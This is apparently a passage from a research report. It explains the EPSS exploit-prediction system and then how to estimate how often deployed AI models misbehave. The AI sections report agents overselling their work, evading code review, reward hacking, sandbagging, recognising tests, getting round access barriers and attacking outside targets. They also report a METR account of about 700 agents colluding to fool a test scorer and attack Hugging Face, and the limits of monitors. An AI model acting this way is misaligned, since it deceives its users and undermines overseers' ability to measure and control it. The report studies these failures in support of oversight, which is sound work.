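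For example, a flaw that lets a remote attacker (weight 0.23) execute code (0.57) has a total of −5.38, or a probability of 0.5%, if the product's maker has no weight of its own and the flaw's record has no references. If Microsoft made the product, the total rises by 2.44 and the probability becomes 5%. Published, ready-to-use attack code adds another 2.00 and raises the probability to 28%. Adding makes sense because the weights are logarithms of odds, so attack code multiplies the odds by 7.4 whatever else is true of the flaw. Unlike the CVSS constants, the weights come from a statistical fit to attack records.

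Later versions need a server. The best documented is version 3, which Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, describe in detail.

The builders first needed *labels*, records of which vulnerabilities attackers had tried to exploit and when. Four partners (Fortinet, AlienVault, Shadowserver and GreyNoise) supplied these from networks of sensors around the world. Some sensors watch the traffic of real organizations, and others are honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attacks. Most sensors compare traffic with signatures of known attacks. For each vulnerability and each day, the label is 1 if any partner reported an attempt to exploit it and 0 otherwise. An attempt counts even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. From July 2016 to December 2022, the partners recorded attempts against 12,243 vulnerabilities, or 6.4% of the 192,035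 published by then.

The builders then collected 1,477 *features* of each vulnerability. More than a thousand identify the vendor. Others cover the type of programming error, phrases in the description, the answers to the CVSS questions, the flaw's age, mentions on Twitter, and whether the flaw is on the US government's KEV list. As a group, the features about published attack code had the most influence on the estimates. The single most influential feature was the number of references in the CVE record.

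The model that connects features to labels consists of *gradient-boosted trees*. Each decision tree splits the vulnerabilities into groups by their features and gives each group an adjustment to its estimated probability. Training runs for 65 rounds, and each round adds a tree fitted to the errors that remain after the previous ones. Unlike the spreadsheet formula, the trees can represent combinations of features, so public attack code could raise the estimate more for a flaw that attackers can reach remotely than for one they can't.

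Once trained, the model runs every day on fresh features. It doesn't use the latest sensor records, even though a flaw under attack today will probably be under attack tomorrow. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. The partners sell their attack data, and scores that moved with it would reveal it. Sensors also miss many attacks, and when the builders tried including recent records, the model gave very low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack. A score therefore rises when attack code appears or the flaw is added to a public list, but not when sensors start detecting attacks.

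### What the probability refers to

An EPSS score of 0.10 means a 10% chance that the partners' sensors record at least one attempt, anywhere, in the next 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues checked whether version 3's probabilities were *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 10% of the flaws with a score of 0.10 do see an attempt. When they plotted predicted against observed rates, the points lay close to the ideal line. The average squared error, known as the Brier score, was 0.0162. This is much lower than the score of about 0.04 that a forecaster would get by giving every flaw the average rate of about 4%, though both scores are low partly because exploitation is rare.

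An uncalibrated score can rank flaws in the right order, but multiplying it by harm doesn't give an expected loss. Even with a perfectly calibrated EPSS score, a company that wants to know its own probability of loss has to estimate how likely it is to be targeted if attacks occur and how likely an attack on it is to succeed. If a flaw has a score of 0.10, the company has a 1 in 100 chance of being targeted, and half of the attacks on it would succeed, its chance of a loss is 1 in 2,000. The company's two estimates can differ between flaws as much as the EPSS scores do.

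### Efficiency, coverage and effort

EPSS's developers judge a rule for choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by three percentages. *Effort* is the share of all vulnerabilities that the rule selects. *Efficiency*, or precision in statistics, is the share of the selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. *Coverage*, or recall, is the share of the exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selects.

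Suppose there are 10,000 vulnerabilities and attackers exploit 300 of them. One rule flags 4,000, including 240 of the exploited ones, so its effort is 40%, its coverage is 80% and its efficiency is 6%. Another rule flags 480, including the same 240. Its coverage is also 80%, but its effort is 4.8% and its efficiency is 50%. A team following the second rule would fix the same 240 exploited vulnerabilities with less than an eighth as many fixes overall.

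A random selection of 4,000 flaws would include about 120 of the exploited ones, so the first rule does only twice as well as chance despite its high coverage. In general, a random selection has coverage equal to its effort, so dividing a rule's coverage by its effort shows how many times better than chance it is.

Each cutoff on a score gives a different rule. Lowering the cutoff raises coverage and usually reduces efficiency, and the *precision-recall curve* plots this trade-off. The area under the curve is roughly the average efficiency over all levels of coverage. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random ranking has an area about equal to the share of flaws that attackers exploit, which is 0.03 in the example.

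### The builders' results

Jacobs and Roytman tested CVSS on 6,550 vulnerabilities, of which attackers had exploited 276. Fixing everything with a score of 7 or more would have meant 2,773 fixes, of which 173 (6.2%) were for exploited flaws. A stricter cutoff didn't help much. Even among flaws with the maximum score of 10, only 9.5% had been exploited, and a team that fixed only the flaws scoring 10 would have missed 85% of the exploited ones.

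Jacobs and colleagues repeated the comparison with EPSS version 3, using attacks from December 2022. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* repeated it with version 4, which came out in March 2025. In each comparison, the EPSS cutoff gives about the same coverage as the CVSS rule.

| Test | Rule | Effort | Coverage | Coverage divided by effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 presentation | CVSS 7 or more | 42.3% | 62.7% | 1.5 |
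| 2019 presentation | EPSS version 1 | 16.7% | 62.7% | 3.8 |
| December 2022 | CVSS 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | 1.4 |
| December 2022 | EPSS version 3 | 7.3% | 82% | 11 |
| Version 4 release, 2025 | CVSS 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 1.5 |
| Version 4 release, 2025 | EPSS version 4 | about 6% | about 75% | 12 |

The CVSS rule was about one and a half times as good as chance in all three tests. It covers most of the exploited flaws mainly because it selects about half of all flaws. These results are strong evidence against using the CVSS base score as a stand-in for likelihood, though CVSS isn't meant to predict attacks.

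EPSS version 3 had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.779, compared with 0.429 for version 2 and 0.051 for the CVSS base score. A random order would have scored about 0.03 or 0.04. For teams that can fix very little, Jacobs and colleagues also give a stricter cutoff of 0.36, which selects 3.5% of vulnerabilities with 78.5% efficiency and 67.8% coverage.

Version 5, the latest, dates from 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives it an area of 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. The list of vulnerabilities and the attack data have both changed since 2022, so this figure doesn't show that version 5 is worse than version 3 was then. A new version can also change a flaw's score overnight, as *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild (2024)* points out, so a jump in the score doesn't always mean that the threat has grown.

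The people who built EPSS also ran all of these tests, and Empirical Security sells support for it. Outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly, because FIRST doesn't share the attack data or the code. The builders did test EPSS on attacks that came after the training period.

Less obviously, most of the flaws in the test were also in the training data. The sensors recorded attacks on almost 8,000 vulnerabilities in December 2022, about two-thirds of the 12,243 that had appeared in the attack records since mid-2016. A model can therefore do very well on this test by recognising old flaws that attackers keep using. That ability is valuable to a company with years of unpatched software, but the test is a much weaker measure of how well the model handles a flaw published last week.

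### Independent tests on new flaws

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested CVSS and EPSS on new vulnerabilities. They reconstructed the scores each vulnerability had 30 days after publication and excluded vulnerabilities already on the KEV list. They then took the top 5% by each score and counted how many were added to the list in the following 180 days. All the EPSS scores came from version 4.

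Of 38,368 vulnerabilities published between 17 March and 31 December 2025, 40 later appeared on the KEV list. The EPSS selection included 16 of them and the CVSS selection included 5, while a random 5% would have included 2. Of 15,141 vulnerabilities published in the first quarter of 2026, 11 later appeared on the list. The EPSS selection included 3 of these and the CVSS selection included 4. In both periods, more than half of the vulnerabilities later listed were in neither selection.

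Coverage was 40%, well below the 75% in the builders' test of version 4, although the effort was similar. Efficiency was below 1%, compared with 47% in that test, but this gap is mostly due to the choice of outcome. Only about 1 in 1,000 of these vulnerabilities joined the KEV list, so even a perfect selection of 1,919 vulnerabilities would have had an efficiency of about 2%.

The study also found that CVSS gives many vulnerabilities the same score, a practical problem that its efficiency and coverage don't show. In the 2025 data, 3,743 vulnerabilities shared a score of 9.8, and the top 5% had room for only 1,678 of them. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the earliest published. Depending on the tie-breaking rule, CVSS could have caught 3 to 9 of the 40, still fewer than EPSS. For early 2026, the range was 1 to 5 of the 11, so the rule determines whether CVSS or EPSS catches more. With only 11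 cases, the 2026 result is weak evidence that EPSS has lost its advantage, but it's a good reason not to treat the advantage as constant.

### Scores that rose too late

The most damaging criticism of EPSS is that its scores often rise only after attacks are widely known. Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, looked at vulnerabilities added to the KEV list between March 2023 and July 2024. Of the 57 that dated from 2023 or later and had a CVSS score of at least 9, 42 had consistently low EPSS scores before listing, mostly below 10%. Another six had scores of around 36% that jumped the day after listing. Of all 250 vulnerabilities added, whatever their CVSS score, more than two-thirds were below the 36% cutoff just before listing.

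The scores did much better on older flaws, but that doesn't necessarily mean they predicted the attacks. A flaw in Apache Flink scored 90% for over a year before it joined the list in May 2024, but Palo Alto Networks had reported extensive attacks on it as early as the winter of 2020–21.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger sample of 1,226 KEV entries, using monthly EPSS scores from before each entry was listed. Only 19.9% of the entries had ever reached 0.5 before listing, and 22.4% had no earlier score. Some missing scores are unavoidable, because a flaw that becomes public and joins the list in the same month leaves no time for a forecast.

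*The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database (2026)* reports a median EPSS score of 73% for vulnerabilities that the EU database marks as actively exploited. These scores can't show that EPSS predicted the attacks, because the vulnerabilities were already known to be exploited. Testing its predictions would require scores from before the exploitation.

FIRST replies that EPSS is "pre-threat intel" and that evidence of actual attacks should override the score. This is sensible advice for a team that already has such evidence, but Parla's complaint is about scores before the listing. Cyentia Institute's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* offers the better defence that EPSS and the KEV list track different outcomes. People compile the list by hand, and an entry records that exploitation happened, whereas EPSS forecasts dated activity on its partners' sensors.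 In December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts against only 53.2% of the flaws on the KEV list, and the list included only 5.9% of the flaws for which the sensors recorded attempts.

The critics' cutoffs are also too high. When an event is rare, a good forecaster will give most cases a low probability, including many in which the event then happens. One vulnerability in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication, which already put it in the top 5%, and it joined the KEV list less than three months later. Parla's method would have counted that early score as a failure.

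Samples made up only of exploited flaws also can't be used to measure efficiency, only coverage. Koscinski and colleagues also examined 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, 13 of which were on the KEV list. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of 7 or more, while EPSS gave none of them more than 0.8 and put nine below 0.1. CVSS had better coverage of the exploited flaws, but this isn't a clear win because it also placed more than half of the 600 in its top three bands.

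These replies only partly answer the criticism. Martinuz and Ceravolo used relative rank instead of a fixed cutoff and included the flaws that were never added to the list, and EPSS still missed 24 of 40. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a new flaw is safe.

### What the sensors can't see

EPSS's attack data include only attacks that its partners detect. CERT/CC (2022) examined version 2 and estimated that only about 10% of published vulnerabilities had a detection signature, so the sensors could not have reported attacks on the other 90%. It also noted that EPSS gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices, and suggested that the sensors mostly protect ordinary offices.

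Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their paper on version 3 of EPSS. Their sensors are biased towards attacks made over a network and are poorly placed to detect those on medical devices, cars or industrial equipment. The sensors also can't distinguish criminals from researchers scanning the internet, although the team believes researchers account for little of the activity. Version 4 added detections of malware and of attacks on individual computers, which should have narrowed the gap in coverage. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization (2026)* still argues that EPSS is biased towards flaws that sensors commonly detect.

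The builders' accuracy figures can't reveal this bias, because the same sensors supply the labels for both training and testing. If attackers exploited a flaw that no sensor could detect, a low score for it would count as correct.

Given these limits, CERT/CC recommends EPSS to teams that install patches, know what software they run, and have spare capacity to handle emergencies, provided their networks resemble the ones with sensors. It advises them to test this by counting false alarms and misses in their own environment. Teams without a reliable inventory of their systems would do better to build one first.

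It advises against EPSS for software vendors and disclosure coordinators, who have to prioritise flaws before a CVE number exists, and for misconfigurations, which never get one. It also describes EPSS as unsuitable for protecting industrial equipment in infrastructure, healthcare or manufacturing. Three new versions of EPSS have come out since this advice, and the warning about sensors may now be somewhat too strong, but EPSS still scores only published CVEs.

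### Conditions for a learned forecast

EPSS works as well as it does because software vulnerabilities suit statistical prediction. Anyone who wants a similar forecast for another kind of finding, such as a model's misbehaviours, should check whether these conditions hold:

- There are many similar cases. The builders of version 3 had 192,035 vulnerabilities, described in largely the same fields, and attack records for more than 12,000 of them.
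- Someone can observe the outcome. A sensor records an attempted attack with a date, and nobody has to judge how serious it was. Outcomes that the sensors miss enter the data as non-events, so the forecast is only as broad as the observation.
- Feedback arrives quickly. The builders can check a 30-day forecast after a month and retrain the model when the world changes. Version 3 lost a little accuracy in its two years of use, and attackers could in principle switch to flaws with low scores, although Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that they had.
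- The labels are independent of the score. Sensors record attempts whether the EPSS score is high or low, and even when the target has already installed the patch, so acting on a forecast doesn't erase the evidence needed to check it. Software vulnerabilities meet this condition only in part, because people decide which attacks to write signatures for, and they probably pay more attention to flaws that already look dangerous.

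## Estimating how often a deployed model misbehaves

EPSS can forecast attacks because software flaws provide many similar cases, observable outcomes, quick feedback and independent labels. Chatbots and coding agents also provide many cases, and researchers have measured how often they misbehave, but the measured rates can vary more than tenfold depending on how misbehavior is defined, who the users are or how the task is worded. Sandbagging is much harder to measure because it distorts the results of the tests meant to detect it.

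### Sycophancy

A chatbot service with hundreds of millions of users has enough conversations in a day to measure even rare sycophancy, and its developer can compare the days before and after an update. Identifying sycophancy is harder, because somebody has to interpret a reply to decide whether the chatbot agreed with the user instead of exercising independent judgement. User reports are a poor guide, since people have little reason to complain when a chatbot praises their bad plans.

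The labels may also become less accurate when the developer acts on them. A model trained against a particular grader may drop the phrases that the grader flags but keep agreeing with users in different wording. The measured rate would then fall further than the real one.

The testing firm Gray Swan publishes its results on new models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gave Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a sycophancy rate of 17.0% in November 2026. Gray Swan measured this rate on test items that it keeps private so that they stay out of training data. The rate would match the rate in real use only if customers asked similar questions in similar proportions.

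A misbehavior rate also needs a stated denominator, such as replies or conversations. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are sycophantic and each conversation has 20 replies. If the sycophantic replies are scattered at random, 18% of conversations contain at least one, so two reports about the same model could correctly give rates of 1% and 18%. If the sycophantic replies instead fill entire conversations, only 1% of conversations contain any.

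The rate of finding A, the chatbot that endorses mistaken plans, can be split into how often conversations contain a mistaken plan and how often the chatbot endorses one. If 1 conversation in 200 contains a mistaken plan and the chatbot endorses a fifth of these plans, finding A occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations. A test can estimate how often the chatbot endorses mistaken plans, but estimating how often conversations contain them requires data from real traffic.

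### Coding agents in real use

Coding agents leave a fuller record than chatbots because the transcript usually contains both what the agent did and what it told the user. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions from real programming work for two kinds of conduct. *Overselling* means leading the user to believe that work is more complete or better checked than it is. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a test or review of the agent's work without permission, which closely resembles finding C, the agent that continues past a limit.

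A language model, Claude Opus 5, read the transcripts and used a detailed rubric to decide whether each kind of conduct was present and whether it was severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant (for example, the agent's reasoning showed that it knew a claim was false) or consequential (for example, unreviewed code went live). While writing the rubric, the researchers had a second model argue against each severe verdict, and they reviewed the disagreements themselves.

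| Conduct | Source of sessions | Number of sessions | Any case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | SWE-chat, a public dataset | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Overselling | Transluce's own work | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Monitor evasion | Transluce's own work | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The figure of around 2% for each behaviour in Transluce's summary applies only to SWE-chat. Across both sources, severe overselling occurred in about 1.1% of sessions. Neither source is a random sample of coding agent use, so 1.1% isn't a general rate either.

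The measured frequency of a misbehavior depends heavily on how it is defined, and about as much on which users are sampled. In SWE-chat, overselling of any kind was 19 times as common as severe overselling. Severe overselling was more than ten times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. On a frequency scale with tenfold steps, changing either the definition or the users can move a finding by a whole level.

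A single user accounted for 41 severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total. Without those cases, the SWE-chat rate would be about 1.1% instead of 1.9%. This user's projects may have produced so many cases because they had explicit rules about code review, whereas many other sessions had no review to evade. The rate per session therefore combines how often an agent meets a check with how often it evades one. A developer who wants to predict the effect of adding checks needs to measure the two separately.

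Overselling ranged from 17.4% of sessions for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but these figures come from 46 and 37 sessions, and people gave the models different work. Transluce warns that the comparison is unreliable and that a fair one would have to give every model the same tasks.

### Errors by the grader

The rate also depends on the grading model. Transluce found that larger judge models could catch agents that misled users by leaving something out, such as a required review that never took place, although this was difficult because the judge had to check the whole transcript. A smaller judge would probably have produced a lower rate for the same sessions. Under the rubric, cases whose severity was unclear from the transcript counted as not severe, so the severe rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

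Some misconduct is easier to grade. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files. It compared language-model judges, hidden tests and automatic detection of edited files against human review. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. The result is encouraging for grading conduct that leaves clear traces, but less so for sycophancy or mild overselling, where many cases are ambiguous.

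When a misbehaviour is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can swamp the real cases. Suppose it occurs in 1% of sessions, and the judge catches 90% of cases but also flags 2% of the clean sessions. The judge then flags 0.9% of all sessions correctly and 1.98% wrongly, for a total of 2.88%, almost three times the true rate. Someone who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

- True rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

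In the example, this is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean sessions instead of 2%, the same 2.88% would imply a true rate of 2.1%. If it wrongly flagged 2.88% of them, there might be no real cases.

People can remove many of the false alarms by reading every flagged session, which is practical when there are only a few hundred. To find the cases the judge missed, they would also have to read a sample of the unflagged sessions, and that sample would have to be very large for a misbehaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions.

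### Test rates and rates in use

Tests are cheaper than studies of real use, but their rates may not carry over to it. Gray Swan has tested 20 models for reward hacking by giving agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measuring the share of runs in which they cheat. In November 2026, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, another test, found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models.

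Other tests produce much higher rates. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as lookups of a known answer. The review also includes a test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model used in most of the SWE-chat sessions.

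| Source | Conduct | Denominator | Setting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Cheating by the four models above | Runs | Test | 0.8% to 18.6% |
| Rogero | Attempted cheating by Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts at tasks | Test | About 80% |
| Transluce | Any monitor evasion by Claude Opus 4.6 | Sessions | Real use | 16.0% |
| Transluce | Any overselling by Claude Opus 4.6 | Sessions | Real use | 34.5% |

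Tests don't overstate misconduct by any fixed factor. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one set of tasks but evaded monitoring in 16.0% of real sessions. But its rate of overselling in real use was higher than any of the four Gray Swan rates. These figures measure somewhat different conduct, and Gray Swan's four models don't appear in Transluce's data. To convert test rates into rates in real use, researchers would have to study the same models in both settings using the same definition, and even then the conversion might not hold for the next model.

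OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap by replaying real work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own employees. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn and had a new model produce that turn with simulated tools. A monitor then graded the result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and the older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%).

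Both models worked on the same tasks, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of Transluce's figures for different models. The gap is also too large to plausibly be due to chance. The absolute rates are less reliable because they cover only one turn per task, and OpenAI recommends them as a signal about internal use because its customers' work differs from its employees'. The rate again depends on how misbehavior is defined. At levels 1 and 2, which include overstated confidence, Astra's rate was 13.62%, more than 200 times its rate at level 3 and above.

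### Goal misgeneralization

Finding C is easier to observe than sycophancy because an agent that exceeds a spending cap leaves a record. But similar cases are hard to find, because the conditions missing from training can differ between models. In the coin game, the agent had learned to run right, so testing it on any number of levels with the coin at the right-hand end would have produced no failures.

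Rogero describes a model that researchers trained to find pneumonia in chest scans. It learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero classes this as reward hacking, but if the training labels were correct, it fits this report's definition of goal misgeneralization better. More tests at the original hospitals would have given a more precise error rate for those hospitals, but not for others.

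The overall rate of a misbehaviour is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs. These weights can matter a lot. In a test included in OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation and recorded whether it took malicious actions against targets outside the task. The model did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

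If 90% of real tasks had the explicit wording, the overall rate would be about 1.6%. If half had it, the rate would be 6.2%. A developer could therefore see the rate nearly quadruple without any change to the model, just because customers had started writing vaguer instructions.

Clearer instructions don't always reduce misbehavior. Rogero reproduces a 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR in which a model cheated in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when the model was asked not to cheat, and it rose to 95% when the model was asked to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of a new condition, because they may guess wrong even about whether it raises or lowers the rate.

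Testers can invent conditions a model hasn't met and see how it behaves, as OpenAI did after it finished training Astra. In one set of workplace tasks, the models ran into a barrier such as a denied request for access. In 64% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do what the barrier was meant to prevent, compared with 19% for Astra. These results are good evidence that Astra respects limits more often, including unfamiliar ones. But they can't be used to estimate how often finding C will occur in use, because nobody knows how closely the invented barriers resemble the ones customers will set up next year.

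### Sandbagging and test recognition

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) points out that when a model sandbags, its score no longer measures what it can do. The low score in Finding B, the model that underperforms on a dangerous-capability test, therefore reassures anyone who trusts the test. The failure leaves no dated record, and people may discover it only when the model does something its developer thought it couldn't.

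Much of the published work uses models that researchers have told or trained to sandbag. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* trains open-weight models to hide their ability at school mathematics when a prompt contains an audit marker. Removing the marker confirms that the ability is still there, so the researchers know whether a model is sandbagging when they test a detector. Such experiments can measure how many planted cases a detector catches, but not how often an ordinary model sandbags. A detector that works on planted cases may also miss a model that learned to sandbag in some other way.

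*Propensities Please* (2026) compares two conditions, so it needs no hidden marker. A model gets a data-analysis question either alone or with a note saying that it has answered ten questions correctly and that models answering more than ten will lose some abilities. A lower score with the note suggests sandbagging. But the instructions also tell the model to underperform covertly on such tests, so a drop may reflect obedience more than the model's own tendencies. The comparison would also miss a model that sandbags in both conditions, because its true ability would be unknown.

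Another method, which neuropsychologists use to detect patients faking memory loss, is to look for scores below chance. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right by guessing. Fewer than 1 guesser in 500 would get 12 or fewer, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this method on small language models instructed to underperform and found that they didn't avoid the correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of these models, Llama-3-8B, mostly chose options by their position in the list, whatever they contained.

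A model that always picks the same position gets about a quarter of the questions right if the correct answers are evenly spread, so its score looks like ignorance. The repeated position is a clue that the low score may not reflect ignorance, but a more capable model could spread its answers evenly. It could also score 50% when it is capable of 90%, and it would pass the neuropsychologists' test because 50% is well above chance.

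Asking a model directly whether it has misbehaved can produce false alarms. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to models that nobody had trained to sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 3 of the 11 questions (27%) and Llama-3.1-8B on 6 (55%), while Gemma 3 27B and two OpenAI models gave no false confessions. Having no false confessions on 11 questions is only weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a model with a rate of 24% would get the same result 5% of the time.

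Developers can also read a model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, can sandbag in ways that evade monitors built to detect sandbagging. This is evidence about Astra's ability, not about how often it sandbags in use. But if those monitors find no sandbagging, that is much weaker evidence of good behavior than it would be for a model that couldn't evade them.

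A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Partly because of this, and partly because it had only a few days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment. In OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks, the rate of mentioning evaluation was 9.6%, still far above the 0.76% in the original traffic.

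If a model recognised half of all tests and behaved perfectly whenever it did, the measured rate would be half the true rate. This error is modest on a scale with tenfold steps. It would be serious if the model recognised nearly all of the tests that would tempt it to misbehave, or if it recognised tests without writing this down. When OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the recognition that the models mentioned doesn't explain the improvement.

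The 12% rate could instead overstate how often Astra would attack real outside targets, because it may attack only when it correctly concludes that the targets aren't real. The UK institute notes that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. The institute was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the results, so it isn't yet clear whether to adjust the rate up or down.

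### What a count of zero can prove

The most serious misbehaviours usually haven't been observed. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that no real conversation triggered the monitor's highest severity level in five months and tens of millions of agent runs inside OpenAI, though the company couldn't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed.

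Observing no cases of a misbehaviour puts an upper limit on its rate. If the misbehaviour occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no cases in N runs is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when pN is about 3. Any rate above 3/N would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time, so 3/N is the 95% upper bound. With 10 million runs and no cases, the bound is 3 in 10 million.

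This bound assumes that the monitor catches every case. If it catches only a share d, the bound becomes 3/(dN), because N runs at that detection rate are equivalent to dN runs with perfect detection. At 1% detection, 10 million runs with no detected cases give a bound of 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the runs would contain an expected 300 real cases, and the monitor would catch 3 of them on average.

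| Share of cases detected | Upper bound after 10 million runs with no detected cases | Real cases this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
| 10% | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 1% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |

A developer can estimate the detection rate, d, by planting known cases of misbehavior and measuring what fraction the monitor finds. This works as long as the real cases resemble the planted ones. A model trying to avoid detection will tend to produce the cases the monitor is worst at finding, so the estimate of d may be too high. If d could be close to zero, the clean record sets no useful limit on how often the model misbehaves.

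The bound also depends on which runs count. Finding C can occur only in runs where the agent meets a limit. If 1 run in 1,000 includes a spending cap, 10 million runs contain only 10,000 relevant ones, and the bound is 3 in 10,000 per encounter with a cap. A condition that hasn't yet occurred has an N of zero, so the data give no bound for it, however many clean runs there are under other conditions.

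The formula also shows how much data a rare finding needs. Finding B in the earlier example had a frequency of 1 in 1,000,000 uses. To establish that the rate is no higher than this, a developer would need 3 million uses with no detected misbehaviour if detection were perfect, or 300 million if only 1% of cases were detected. A misbehaviour this rare can still be harmful enough to rank first, so a developer may have to place it in the queue long before there is enough data to check its position.

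### Copies of a model are not independent

The 3/N calculation treats each run as an independent trial, like a coin toss. But copies of a model share weights, so whatever leads one to misbehave is likely to affect others in the same situation. Copies can also influence each other directly.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents an extreme case. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them made contact through a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They shared the aim of finding a way to fool the test's automatic scorer, and they delegated work to each other. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received assignments that traced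 back to a single organizer.

The attack grew out of joint projects on one message board, so for forecasting it is closer to one event than to 700. Treating the agents as 700 independent cases would therefore give a falsely precise rate per agent. The next large test might produce no such event or a much bigger one. The conditions were also unusual, because most of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

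Statisticians allow for dependence between runs by using a smaller effective number of runs. If runs come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between runs in the same group, N runs carry about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. For example, 10 million runs in groups of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 99,000 independent runs. The upper bound after a count of zero then rises from 3 in 10 million to about 3 in 100,000. A monitor that misses 99% of cases raises the bound by about the same factor, and if both problems are present, the factors multiply.

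The correlation between agents' failures is hard to estimate before anything has gone wrong. Agents can work separately for months without showing any sign of it, because it appears only when they find a way to communicate or all meet the same unfamiliar condition. It would be prudent to count how many kinds of task, customers and software environments the runs cover, as well as the runs themselves, since a million runs of one task add little to what the first few thousand showed.

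Multiplying likelihood by harm is also less reliable when agents' actions depend on one another. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Multiplying the average harm from an agent working alone by 700 would therefore have given a poor estimate of the harm the 700 could do together.

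## Rating the harm a misbehaviour does

Ranking by expected harm also requires estimating how much damage a misbehaviour does when it occurs. CVSS rates damage to computers and data, which leaves out most of the harm from findings A and B. Experiments on sycophancy have mostly found modest effects on users, and one found that sycophantic advice helped people more than no advice. The harm from sandbagging depends on which decisions rely on the test results, and the harm from an agent that ignores limits depends on what it can access, so neither has a fixed severity.

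### What CVSS counts as impact

A flaw harms confidentiality if it lets an attacker read data they shouldn't see, integrity if it lets them change data, and availability if it lets them stop a system from working. According to *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, version 4.0 rates these losses separately for the flawed system and for other systems. Scorers set the base score by assuming what FIRST calls the reasonable worst case across the places where organizations run the software.

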